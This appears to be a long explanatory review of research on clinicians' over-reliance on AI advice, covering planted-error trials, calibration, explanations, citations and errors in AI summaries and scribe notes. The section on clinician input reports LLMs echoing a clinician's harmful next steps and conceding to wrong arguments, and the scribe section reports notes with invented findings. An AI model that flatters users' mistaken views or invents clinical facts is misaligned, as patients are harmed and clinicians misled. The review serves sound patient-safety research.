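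These averages appear to cover all six cases, although only three contained errors, so they probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation. The second group gave about 132 first-choice diagnoses, so an unadjusted gap of 14.4 points amounts to about 19 more wrong ones. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, all 19 came from the 66 diagnoses in cases with planted errors, and the errors changed about 29% of those diagnoses. The share would be higher among doctors who read the recommendations, perhaps around 40%. The assumption that the groups did equally well could be wrong, because doctors who noticed one error may have become suspicious of the correct recommendations too.

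The trial's main limitation for judging harm is that no group of doctors worked without advice. The control group had correct advice, so the 14 points measure the difference between correct and wrong advice. A hospital deciding whether to use the software needs to know how much worse its doctors would do with wrong advice than with none. Part of the 14 points is probably the benefit of correct advice, which the second group didn't get, and the rest is harm from the wrong advice.

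In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, only two points above those who could not, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from four points worse to eight points better. If correct advice adds so little, most of the gap in the Qazi trial would be harm from the wrong advice. But Goh's doctors had to question the model themselves. Correct advice may have helped Qazi's doctors more because they received a finished recommendation, which was much easier to adopt.

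In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions, received information from a fictitious AI, and then answered again. When the information was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct management plans by 29, yet the doctors' confidence rose slightly. In everyday cases where the information was right, correct diagnoses rose by 13 points. These changes are measured from the doctors' own first answers, so the 24-point fall is damage done by wrong information, not the loss of help that right information would have given. It makes up roughly two thirds of the difference between the effects of right and wrong advice. If the same proportion held in the Qazi trial, about nine of the 14 points there would be damage, but this is a rough guide at best because the tasks were so different.

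Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the 20-hour training course may have reduced the effect considerably without removing it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested prompts designed to make trained doctors more careful.

### Nurses who accepted half the wrong advice

Most research on automation bias in medicine involves doctors, but nurses also assess patients and decide when to call for help. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) studied 59 registered nurses and nine physicians recruited through a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation written by an LLM, and accepted or rejected it. Ten recommendations were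 correct and 11 were wrong. On the same screen, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the recommendation, how transparent they found it, and how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether the AI had been right, and gained or lost ten points accordingly.

Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). Fifty decisions went unrecorded when a 45-second limit ran out, and the researchers counted these as rejections. Excluding those decisions, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the correct ones.

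Participants accepted 84% of the correct recommendations and half of the wrong ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. Overall they made the right choice about 66% of the time. Someone who rejected every recommendation would have been right 52% of the time, because the AI was wrong that often.

The trust ratings also suggest that participants could partly tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. Before receiving any feedback, they rated their trust in wrong recommendations an average of 0.77 points lower on the seven-point scale, yet they still accepted half of them. Choudhury and colleagues do not conclude that people recognised an error and accepted it anyway, since an average over many decisions cannot establish this. Some participants may have noticed the errors and rejected them while others noticed nothing. But a survey in which staff say they are wary of the AI's weaker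 advice could easily mislead a hospital, because their wariness may not be strong enough to make them reject it.

Participants learned after every case whether the AI had been right, and by the end they had seen it fail 11 times. Clinicians in hospitals rarely get such prompt and complete feedback. However, the study offers only weak support for the idea that a run of correct answers makes people less careful. After four correct recommendations, 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted the first wrong one, which is below the average for all the wrong recommendations. Four correct answers may be too few to build much trust, or the first wrong recommendation may have been easy to spot.

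The study has other weaknesses as a measure of harm. Participants did not give their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so some who accepted a wrong recommendation might have reached the same conclusion alone. The panel company did not check participants' professional licences. Nurses do not usually make diagnoses like these by themselves, so in practice a doctor would have a chance to catch the mistake.

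### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

A larger study suggests the opposite. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) tested 223 dermatologists, most of them recruited through a German professional association. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", then saw the AI's rating beside their own and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the AI was right about 80% of the time, and had arranged for it to be wrong for five of the 24 images.

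The dermatologists rarely changed their answers. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to a correct answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (RAIR 0.10). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (RSR 0.86). Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, although the rounded figures, 63% and roughly 65%, make the gain look larger. They would have been 79% accurate if they had followed the AI every time.

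Küper and colleagues recorded participants' answers before the AI's advice appeared, so their data separate the mistakes the AI caused from those it only matched, as in the pneumonia example. The AI gave wrong advice 1,115 times across all 223 participants, and the final answer was wrong in 625 of those cases, or 56%. In 543 of the 625, the dermatologist had been wrong before seeing the advice. The advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in the other 82 cases, or 7% of the 1,115. A study that recorded only final answers would have reported a figure about eight times as large. This difference in method is the main reason results in this field vary so widely. It also means that the 50% in the nurse study and the 80% implied by the mammography study are closer to upper limits than to estimates of harm.

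The study's design may partly explain the low reliance. Having to commit to an answer first probably makes people defend it, and in ordinary work a doctor often sees the software's suggestion before forming an opinion. The scoring also counted any slider position between 41 and 60 as wrong, whatever the lesion was, so a dermatologist who took account of the AI and moved from 30 to 55 on a malignant lesion was counted as having ignored it. The dermatologists were also classifying skin lesions, which is the core of their training, whereas the nurses were judging diagnoses across general medicine.

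Even with these reservations, the study is a useful corrective to the mammography results because it found that ignoring good advice accounted for far more wrong answers than following bad advice. Dermatologists left 1,245 of their errors in place when the AI had the right answer, while the AI introduced 82 errors. Those who trusted the system more were more likely to take its good advice, but also more likely to abandon a correct answer when the system was wrong. Encouraging or discouraging trust in general will therefore tend to reduce one kind of error and increase the other, unless readers also get better at telling good advice from bad.

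### Experience, difficulty and workload

Experience protects clinicians to some extent. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists did better than less experienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, but there were only five of them, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. In the nurse study, participants with more than ten years' experience showed a larger difference in trust between correct and wrong recommendations. Choudhury and colleagues treat this result as a hypothesis because it came from an exploratory analysis of a small sample.

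But some of the protection comes from following advice less often. Among the dermatologists, more years in practice were associated with a higher RSR and a lower RAIR, so experienced doctors were less likely to be misled by wrong advice but also less likely to benefit from correct advice. Both effects were small. Dermatologists with up to five years' experience gained almost the same amount from the AI as those with more, about one percentage point or less in each group.

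Expertise does not help clinicians much if it doesn't enable them to recognise the particular error. Digital Health Insights reported in September 2026 on experiments in which doctors deferred to an AI despite evidence that it was wrong. In one, patients healed at the same rate with and without a treatment, but the doctors did not notice that the treatment had no effect. They were no better at identifying the AI's errors than lay people in an earlier study by the same researchers.

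Participants in the nurse study trusted the AI less in cases they found harder. In those cases, their trust also differed less between correct and wrong recommendations, so they were less able to tell which advice to distrust. Doctors have the most to gain from advice in hard cases, because they already know the answer in easy ones.

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, an article on liability for medical AI, says that workload, time pressure and complex tasks make deference more likely. It also concludes that hospitals can reduce automation bias but cannot reliably remove it. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* adds fatigue, because a tired reader has less attention to divide. In the nurse study, the half of participants who had 45 seconds per case accepted 50.5% of the wrong recommendations, and the half with unlimited time accepted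 49.5%. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of time, because the two groups also saw different cases and far more of the timed participants had over ten years' experience.

### From experiments to hospitals

The main studies differ in what they compared as well as in their results.

| Study | Readers | Wrong advice | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 | Same readers, correct suggestions | 37 to 60 points fewer right |
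| Qazi and colleagues | 44 doctors | 3 of 6 | Other doctors, correct advice | Score 14 points lower across all cases |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 59 nurses, 9 physicians | 11 of 21 | No unaided answer | 50% accepted |
| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | 5 of 24 | Own first answer | 7 points fewer right |

In all four studies, as in the hotel-review study, the advice was wrong far more often than anyone would tolerate in a product. No hospital would use software that was wrong in half its cases, so the results don't forecast how many patients will come to harm. People sometimes dismiss the results because of these error rates, but in the earlier calculation, planted errors inflate only the share of advice that is wrong, not the share of wrong advice that readers follow.

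They may even understate the share of wrong advice that readers follow. A doctor who has seen 300 good summaries in a row may be more likely to accept the next bad one than a participant who has just caught two mistakes. Newer LLMs make fewer errors than GPT-4o did, but if that makes readers less vigilant, they will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors and lose some of the benefit. Only an extreme drop in vigilance would cancel all of it. If the error rate fell from 5% to 1% while the share of errors that readers follow rose from 35% to 70%, wrong decisions would still fall by 60%.

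The type of error also affects whether clinicians accept wrong advice. Researchers design planted errors to be clearly wrong by an agreed standard, and often to have clinical consequences. An LLM's own errors may be subtler or more absurd, and nobody has established which is more common among the cases that reach a doctor. How an answer is presented, including its citations and explanations, can also affect how many readers accept it.

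Participants in these experiments know that no patient will suffer from their decisions. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* acknowledges that this may have changed how much doctors relied on the advice in its online experiment. Some doctors probably take more care with real patients, which would make the experiments too pessimistic about them. But *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* reports that automation bias and complacency tend to increase when workload is high and the consequences are serious, because users often decide consciously to rely on an imperfect system. Both conditions are fairly typical of emergency departments.

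Doctors also have more ways to discover a mistake with a real patient than with a written case, which contains only the details written into it. They can repeat the examination, order another test, ask a colleague, or wait a few hours and see what happens. Choudhury and colleagues cite a study in which intensive care clinicians often followed part of an AI's treatment advice and rejected or postponed the rest, which a simple choice between accepting and rejecting cannot capture. They think this makes actual reliance more complicated than their own results suggest.

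However, participants usually have an uninterrupted half hour and one case at a time. The doctors in the Qazi trial had an average of 12.5 minutes for each diagnosis, and nobody asked them about another patient while they worked. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised studies of LLM advice have used written cases or structured tasks, not advice given during a consultation. Its own trial tested live advice, but in simulated consultations, and also reported a sign of over-reliance.

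Electrocardiograms offer some evidence from real patients. The machine that records the heart's electrical activity also prints a suggested diagnosis, so it is a much older and simpler display-only system. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of printouts that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with drugs that control the heart's rhythm or prevent clots. Drugs that prevent clots can cause serious bleeding, so the wrong printouts put some patients at risk of physical injury.

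Some of the quarter of clinicians who accepted the wrong diagnosis would probably have misread the trace on their own, so the machine's contribution was somewhat smaller than a quarter. But they accepted it even though they were treating real patients and could check the text against the recording itself.

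## What makes wrong text convincing

The machine in the electrocardiogram study printed only a diagnosis, and clinicians still accepted a wrong one in a quarter of cases. An LLM usually also gives reasons and words its answer confidently. It sometimes lists sources, and it often agrees with what the reader already thinks. Any of these features could raise the share of wrong advice that readers follow. But patients benefit if doctors accept right answers more readily, so the test for each feature is whether it raises RAIR without lowering RSR.

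### Confident wording

In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a consultant surgeon said junior colleagues reveal their mistakes through signs such as "the uncertainty in their voice", and worried that a confident AI answer has no such sign. Of the 22 participants, 17 raised the same concern. The participants described what they fear, which may differ from how they behave.

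An LLM produces hedges as it does all its text, by choosing likely words, so a sentence can sound confident without good grounds. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, suggest that training contributes to this. Developers train models mostly on tasks that have an answer, and seldom teach them explicitly when to decline.

Researchers test whether a program's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the answers are right. If a program attaches 80% confidence to each of 100 answers, about 80 should be right. Suppose it attaches 90% confidence to 60 answers and gets 48 right (80%), and attaches 60% to 40 others and gets 26 right (65%). It is ten points too confident in the first group and five points too cautious in the second. The expected calibration error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group, which here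 is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. GPT-5's average confidence was 81% and its accuracy was 83%, so it was slightly underconfident. GPT-4o's average confidence was 91%, but its accuracy was 78%. Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, averaged 99% confidence and was right on half the questions. GPT-5 was wrong with high confidence on about 3% of the questions, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. LLMs are therefore not always overconfident, at least on exam questions.

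GPT-5 did much worse when the researchers replaced the right option with "insufficient information". It chose one of the remaining wrong options 81% of the time, though its average confidence fell to 69%. This test is a little unfair because the question still contained enough information to answer it, so "insufficient information" was not quite true either. But doctors sometimes ask questions that leave out the right answer. If a doctor asks whether a rash is measles or scarlet fever and it is neither, an answer that picks the more likely of the two will mislead.

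Readers normally see no confidence figure and have to judge from the prose how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this. They showed 301 American adults questions with an LLM's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They then compared these estimates with the probabilities the model had computed for its answers.

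For a randomly drawn pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal probability was higher for the right one about 75 to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one 59 to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, and most of it was lost in the wording. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had deliberately chosen many questions that were hard for the models. Someone who assumed an exam of normal difficulty would have overestimated their accuracy too.

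When the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure", participants' confidence dropped. Matching the phrase to the model's internal probability helped them judge which answers were right, but it did not improve their own answers, because they mostly knew too little to find better ones. A doctor can do more with a doubtful answer, such as order a test or ask a colleague.

Better hedging would help only if developers could produce it reliably. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested existing methods for estimating a model's confidence during medical consultations, with 1% to 100% of the patient's information available, and found the estimates unstable. A model can also misstate a sound estimate when putting it into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that LLMs expressed likelihood and uncertainty in consistent but miscalibrated language, and that giving them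 proper statistics was not enough to fix this.

### Explanations

A doctor who can see why a program reached a diagnosis should be able to spot bad reasons. The FDA's exclusion for some advisory software depends partly on this.

The best-known test, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), had discouraging results. It involved hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanations were images showing which features the model had used.

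Patient Safety Learning's summary of the same title (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reverse that loss. The 11.3 points are measured against a baseline, so they are all harm from the advice, unlike the gap in the Qazi trial. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes images showing that the biased model relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These images gave clinicians the information they needed to reject the advice, but made little difference.

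The pictures Jabbour used as explanations may be hard to interpret. LLM explanations are written in prose, which is easier to follow and perhaps easier to believe. *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023), a small early study, found that LLM explanations made three experienced doctors more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, although 5% to 30% of the outputs contained possible errors.

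A later randomised experiment had a more favourable result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. The single diagnosis added 5.0 points and the list 2.5, but either of these gains could be due to chance.

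Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's mistakes. Their figures show this compared with the list, but not compared with the bare diagnosis. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, and those who saw only a diagnosis did so 25 to 31% of the time. The reasoning didn't make the errors more convincing either. It seems to have helped mainly when GPT-4 was right, as radiologists accepted its correct diagnoses a little more often. GPT-4 also got 16 of the 20 cases right when it had to reason first, instead of 15, so the 30% figure comes from only four cases.

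Radiologists did much worse with the list, giving its first diagnosis in 63 to 80% of the cases where that diagnosis was wrong. Doctors learn to think in such lists, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so readers stop considering anything else. However, the first diagnosis was wrong in only seven cases, and the radiologists might have made some of those mistakes unaided. The study did not record what each of them thought before seeing the advice.

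Length alone cannot explain these results, because the list and the reasoning were both about 200 words long. But lay participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues did trust long explanations more than short ones, without telling right answers from wrong any better. A reader who doesn't know the subject can only notice that a long explanation is thorough, whereas a radiologist can check it against the scan.

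A reader who checks every step of a model's written reasoning may still miss an error. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that this reasoning can justify an answer that the model reached because of something the reasoning never mentions. For example, a model might settle on pneumonia because the referral letter suggests it, then argue for it from the patient's fever and white cell count. Every sentence in the argument could be true, even though it omits a finding that points to a clot in the lung. The doctor would have to check the patient's record to find it.

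### Citations

A citation gives the reader something outside the text to check. Many medical systems now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and the LLM writes its answer from the results. This reduces some errors, but the cited passages may be about the right disease without supporting the answer.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built such a system for dermatology, called CORA, and tested how doctors respond to its citations. For the questions in the doctors' test, CORA searched 72 European clinical guidelines and a standard textbook. One model planned the search, checked whether the passages were sufficient, and searched up to twice more if they were not. Llama-4 Scout, which hospitals can run on their own computers, then chose an answer using only the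 ten best passages and listed the ones it used.

Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions. For every question they went through the same steps.

1. They answered alone.
2. They saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with the relevant sentences highlighted but the names of the sources hidden.
3. They marked each passage as supporting CORA's answer or not. The instructions told them to do this regardless of whether they thought the answer was right.
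4. They kept their first answer or changed it.

CORA made its own mistakes, whereas in most experiments on wrong advice the researchers planted them. It was right on about 86% of the questions from which the researchers drew their sample, so the error rate was also closer to a real product's. Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with CORA, and only one of the 46 did worse. RAIR was 64% and RSR was 65%, which suggests fairly balanced reliance. But these averages combine very different results for answers that seemed to have support and answers that did not.

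| Physician's view of the citations | First wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | First right, CORA wrong: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who had the right answer almost always kept it when they thought no passage supported CORA's wrong one. When a passage did seem to support the wrong answer, they gave up the right one in 15 of 23 cases.

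The physicians had good reason to defer to CORA when a citation seemed to support its answer. The table shows that, among disagreements in which either the physician or CORA was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 (84%) where a citation seemed to support it, and in 50 of 75 (67%) where none did. But apparent support misleads a physician when she most needs a reliable clue, because a passage on the right subject makes a wrong answer look verified.

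The result comes from a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for keeping a right answer is 17% to 53% where a citation seemed supportive and 79% to 100% where none did. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be pure chance, but it could be much smaller than 57 points.

More seriously, the researchers did not randomly assign support. Physicians judged it themselves after seeing CORA's answer. One who was already inclined to change her mind may have read the passage more generously, in which case the citation did not persuade her. Harder questions may also have left physicians less sure of their first answers and less able to see what was wrong with a passage. An exam's answer key can be out of date, so a current guideline may occasionally have supported an answer that was marked wrong. Because every participant saw citations, the study cannot show whether physicians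 would have resisted CORA's errors better without them. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call for experiments that vary the quality of citations separately from the correctness of answers.

Other work they review makes a real effect more plausible. In one study, citations increased people's stated trust in LLM answers even when the citations were random. In another, the sources that LLMs cited for medical claims often failed to support the claims or even contradicted them. The physicians in the CORA study read the passages because they had to rate them, but a busy doctor who sees reference numbers may not open any of the sources.

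Chanda and colleagues chose Llama-4 Scout because a clinic could realistically run it, although it is not among the strongest models. In their benchmark of the software alone, GPT-5 with the same search system answered 93% of questions correctly. A stronger model would give physicians fewer wrong answers, but the remaining ones might be harder to recognise because it would be less likely to make obvious mistakes.

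### Agreement with the reader

Trainee general practitioners in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, described working out their own diagnoses and then using an LLM as a second opinion to check them. If the LLM agrees, the doctor has reason to be more confident only if the LLM would have produced the same diagnosis without being given hers.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested whether a clinician's input changes a model's recommendations. They gave 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to 21 versions of eight models, most of which differed in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each version listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone, and then again with a clinician's list included. The researchers ran every combination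 20 times and instructed the models to analyse each case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

The models' answers still became more like the clinician's. When the clinician's list came from the published experts, the share of runs with at least three diagnoses in common with that list rose from 66% to 94%, and the share with at least three next steps in common rose from 20% to 54%. In a separate test using GPT-4o and lists that real clinicians had written, the share with three shared diagnoses rose even more, from 8% to 79%.

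An expert's list can help because it contains good ideas. Models given one included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, though they may have just copied it from the list. To imitate a mistaken clinician, the researchers removed the right diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest. The models then included the right diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average than they had without a list. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

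In the pneumonia example, the doctor was wrong and the program right for 20 patients, and the doctor switched for 12 of them. Suppose she had typed in her own diagnosis first, and the program had repeated it for five of the 20. Both would then have been wrong about those five. If she still switched in 60% of the remaining 15 cases, she would have corrected nine diagnoses instead of 12. Repeating her diagnosis would also have stopped the program from contradicting some of her right answers, but it had contradicted only ten of them in the original example.

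Doctors rated 246 of the mistaken clinician's next steps as potentially harmful, for example because a step delayed a necessary treatment or exposed the patient to an unnecessary procedure. The table shows the average share of these steps that the models repeated.

| Worst likely result of the step | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild harm | 58% | 22% |
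| Moderate harm | 55% | 23% |
| Severe harm | 41% | 10% |
| Death | 32% | 5% |

Lopez and colleagues propose using the second column as a safeguard by running the model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appear in most of the answers. They calculate that this would cut harmful repetition by 58 to 84%, depending on severity, while keeping about 73% of the helpful steps from the expert lists. The reduction is real but probably overstated, because the first column counts a step even if it appeared in only one of the 20 answers, while a doctor who asks once sees only one answer. A fairer baseline would be the average share of harmful steps in a single answer, which is lower. The vote also does little when a model makes the same mistake consistently. GPT-4o repeated 30% of the potentially fatal steps in more than half of its runs.

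Letting models reason for longer had no consistent effect on harmful repetition across the model families, though it did help GPT-5. The mistaken clinician's input raised GPT-5's overlap with harmful steps by 15.5 percentage points when the model answered without reasoning, but by only 4.5 to 6.5 points when it reasoned first.

How much a doctor can learn from a model's agreement depends on how often the model also gives in to wrong arguments. The researchers had a simulated clinician argue for the right diagnosis when the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model had chosen the right one. GPT-4o switched to the clinician's view in 100% of cases where the clinician was right and 97% where the clinician was wrong, so a doctor who persuades it learns almost nothing about whether she is right. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 switched in about 27% of cases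 where the clinician was right and 6 or 7% where the clinician was wrong. Because they switched roughly four times as often to a right diagnosis as to a wrong one, persuading them is evidence that the doctor is right, but they also kept most of their own wrong diagnoses.

None of these tests involved a human reader, so they measured how far models echo clinicians but not how much the echo affects what clinicians do. Some of the cases may also have been in the models' training data, which would probably have made the models harder to mislead than they would be with a new patient. The echo is hard to detect because the model presents the doctor's own idea as part of a fresh analysis. She might discount it if the model wrote "I agree with you" instead. In the dermatology study by Küper and colleagues, committing to an answer first may have helped doctors resist wrong advice. A doctor who wants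 both that protection and an independent second opinion would have to form her view before consulting the model and not mention it in her question.

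## Summaries, notes and draft messages: errors the reader cannot see

When a program suggests pneumonia, a doctor can check the suggestion against the patient and the X-ray. A summary is harder to check because she reads it instead of the record, which is the evidence she would check it against. She also can't form her own view before reading the summary, because she reads it to form one.

Invented statements are easier to check than missing facts. If a summary includes a heart attack that the patient never had, the doctor can search the record for it, and she has a reason to do so if it surprises her or affects her decision. But to be sure that nothing important is missing, she would have to read the record, and the hospital bought the summarizing software so that she wouldn't have to. Software that looks for missing facts has the same difficulty. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026)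 explains that there is no fixed set of claims to verify. The checker has to go through the record, decide which facts matter, and then look for each of them in the summary.

Readers can check for a missing fact if they know what kind of fact to look for. A doctor who always opens the allergy list before prescribing will find an allergy even if the summary leaves it out. Readers are most likely to miss omitted facts that they don't routinely check for.

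### A blood thinner that drops out of the summary

In an invented case, a 74-year-old woman takes apixaban, a blood thinner, because an irregular heartbeat raises her risk of a stroke. She comes into hospital with a lump in her liver, and a doctor who has never met her takes over her care.

1. Software turns 180 pages of notes into a one-page summary. It includes the irregular heartbeat, her blood pressure tablets and the scan, but leaves out the apixaban, which a cardiologist started eight months ago and mentioned in a clinic letter.
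2. The doctor reads the summary. Everything in it is true, so nothing in it makes her suspicious.
3. She orders a liver biopsy for the next morning. Doctors normally stop blood thinners before this procedure, but she doesn't know there is one to stop.
4. The request form asks whether the patient takes a blood thinner. The doctor looks at the summary and ticks "no".
5. The radiologist reads the form and asks the patient whether she has started any new tablets. She says no, because she has taken apixaban for months.
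6. He takes the biopsy, and she bleeds heavily into her abdomen.

At step 4 the missing fact turns into a false statement. The summary left out the blood thinner, but on the form the doctor states that the patient doesn't take one, and the radiologist has less reason to question that than a blank. The doctor had a clue at step 2 from her training, not from the text. She might have wondered why this patient apparently didn't take a blood thinner, since many people with this kind of heartbeat do. A pharmacist who asked the patient to name all her tablets would probably have caught the error, because that check doesn't depend on the summary.

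Suppose the summary had instead listed apixaban for a patient who had never taken it. The doctor would have postponed the biopsy and asked the patient when she took her last tablet, and her puzzled answer would have exposed the mistake. Invented statements can still lead to injuries, but they often prompt the reader to ask a question.

Sometimes a summary lacks a fact because the software never received it. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026) asked hospital staff to rate summaries from a cancer care app made by the researchers' own employer. Some of the staff's comments concerned dosing errors, but the team found that the model had not been given the medication information the rater expected. Similarly, if the cardiologist's letter had stayed in another hospital's system, the summary could have matched its source and still lacked the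 apixaban, and comparing the two would not have revealed the omission.

### How often summaries and notes go wrong

The earlier calculation assumed that 5% of AI text is wrong. Published error rates for summaries and notes are mostly much higher, but they depend heavily on what the reviewers counted.

Lin and colleagues cite two evaluations of AI-written clinical summaries. Williams and colleagues (2025) found missing facts in 47% of GPT-4's emergency department summaries and hallucinations in 42%. Kahl and colleagues (2026) reported that clinicians found 46 missing facts and five hallucinations in 147 AI-generated chart summaries. At most five of those summaries (3.4%) contained hallucinations, so the rate was at least twelve times higher in the first evaluation. Better software probably explains some of the difference, and the rest may come from different kinds of summary or different definitions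 of hallucination. Missing facts were more common than hallucinations in both evaluations, narrowly in the first and by about nine to one in the second.

Clinicians may also overlook many missing facts when they read without help. Lin and colleagues used past hospital admissions to train a program, OmitEHR, to predict which sentences in the notes clinicians would cover in their own summaries. For a new admission, it selects the 100 sentences it rates most likely to be included and shows those that the AI summary doesn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked of these for each of 25 admissions. An average of 5.6 of the ten were clinically meaningful according to at least one of the clinicians.

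Kahl's clinicians found about one missing fact for every three summaries, so the rate in Lin's study was roughly 18 times as high. Clinicians overlooking missing facts can explain at most part of that difference. The summaries in Lin's study covered a whole hospital stay in a short narrative, so they had to leave out a great deal, and clinicians shown a possibly missing fact with a written rationale may be inclined to agree that it belongs. Even so, a missing fact is much easier to recognise when someone names it than to notice unprompted.

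AI note-takers, also called AI scribes, listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. The most detailed study of their errors is *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which covers 565 notes drafted by three commercial products from 142 simulated or scripted consultations, none with real patients. An AI model searched every note 12 times for possible errors. Two models then reviewed the 5,898 possible errors it rated important enough to check, with instructions to reject any that they could defensibly reject, and a third settled disagreements. They upheld 618, many of them duplicates, and 177 notes (31.3%) had at least one upheld error.

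Some of the errors could injure a patient. Two of the products recorded findings from a physical examination after telephone consultations. In one of these, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, yet the note had an examination section describing the rash. Another note recorded half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. A third replaced a patient's ibuprofen for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug nobody had mentioned. When a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

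The products had no patient record, so they sometimes invented a name, sex or date that a hospital's system would have supplied. Excluding those errors, the rate falls to 24.8%.

The team sells tools for evaluating AI, so it benefits commercially if hospitals worry about errors, though it published its method and tested none of its own products. A clinician with no other role in the study judged all 12 sampled findings to be real errors. Her agreement is limited evidence, because she and a physician on the team also accepted all 13 of the rejected candidate errors they saw. Either those candidates were real errors too, or clinicians tend to agree with any suggested error.

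Fox and colleagues then measured how much the rate depends on the reviewer. They compared four ways of judging the 1,295 possible errors in 115 of the notes. The strict instruction was to reject any possible error that could defensibly be rejected, while the lenient one was to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
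|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Someone could therefore truthfully report that about a quarter of these notes contain an error, or that nearly all of them do. A hospital can learn little from a vendor's single error rate unless it also knows what instructions the reviewers followed.

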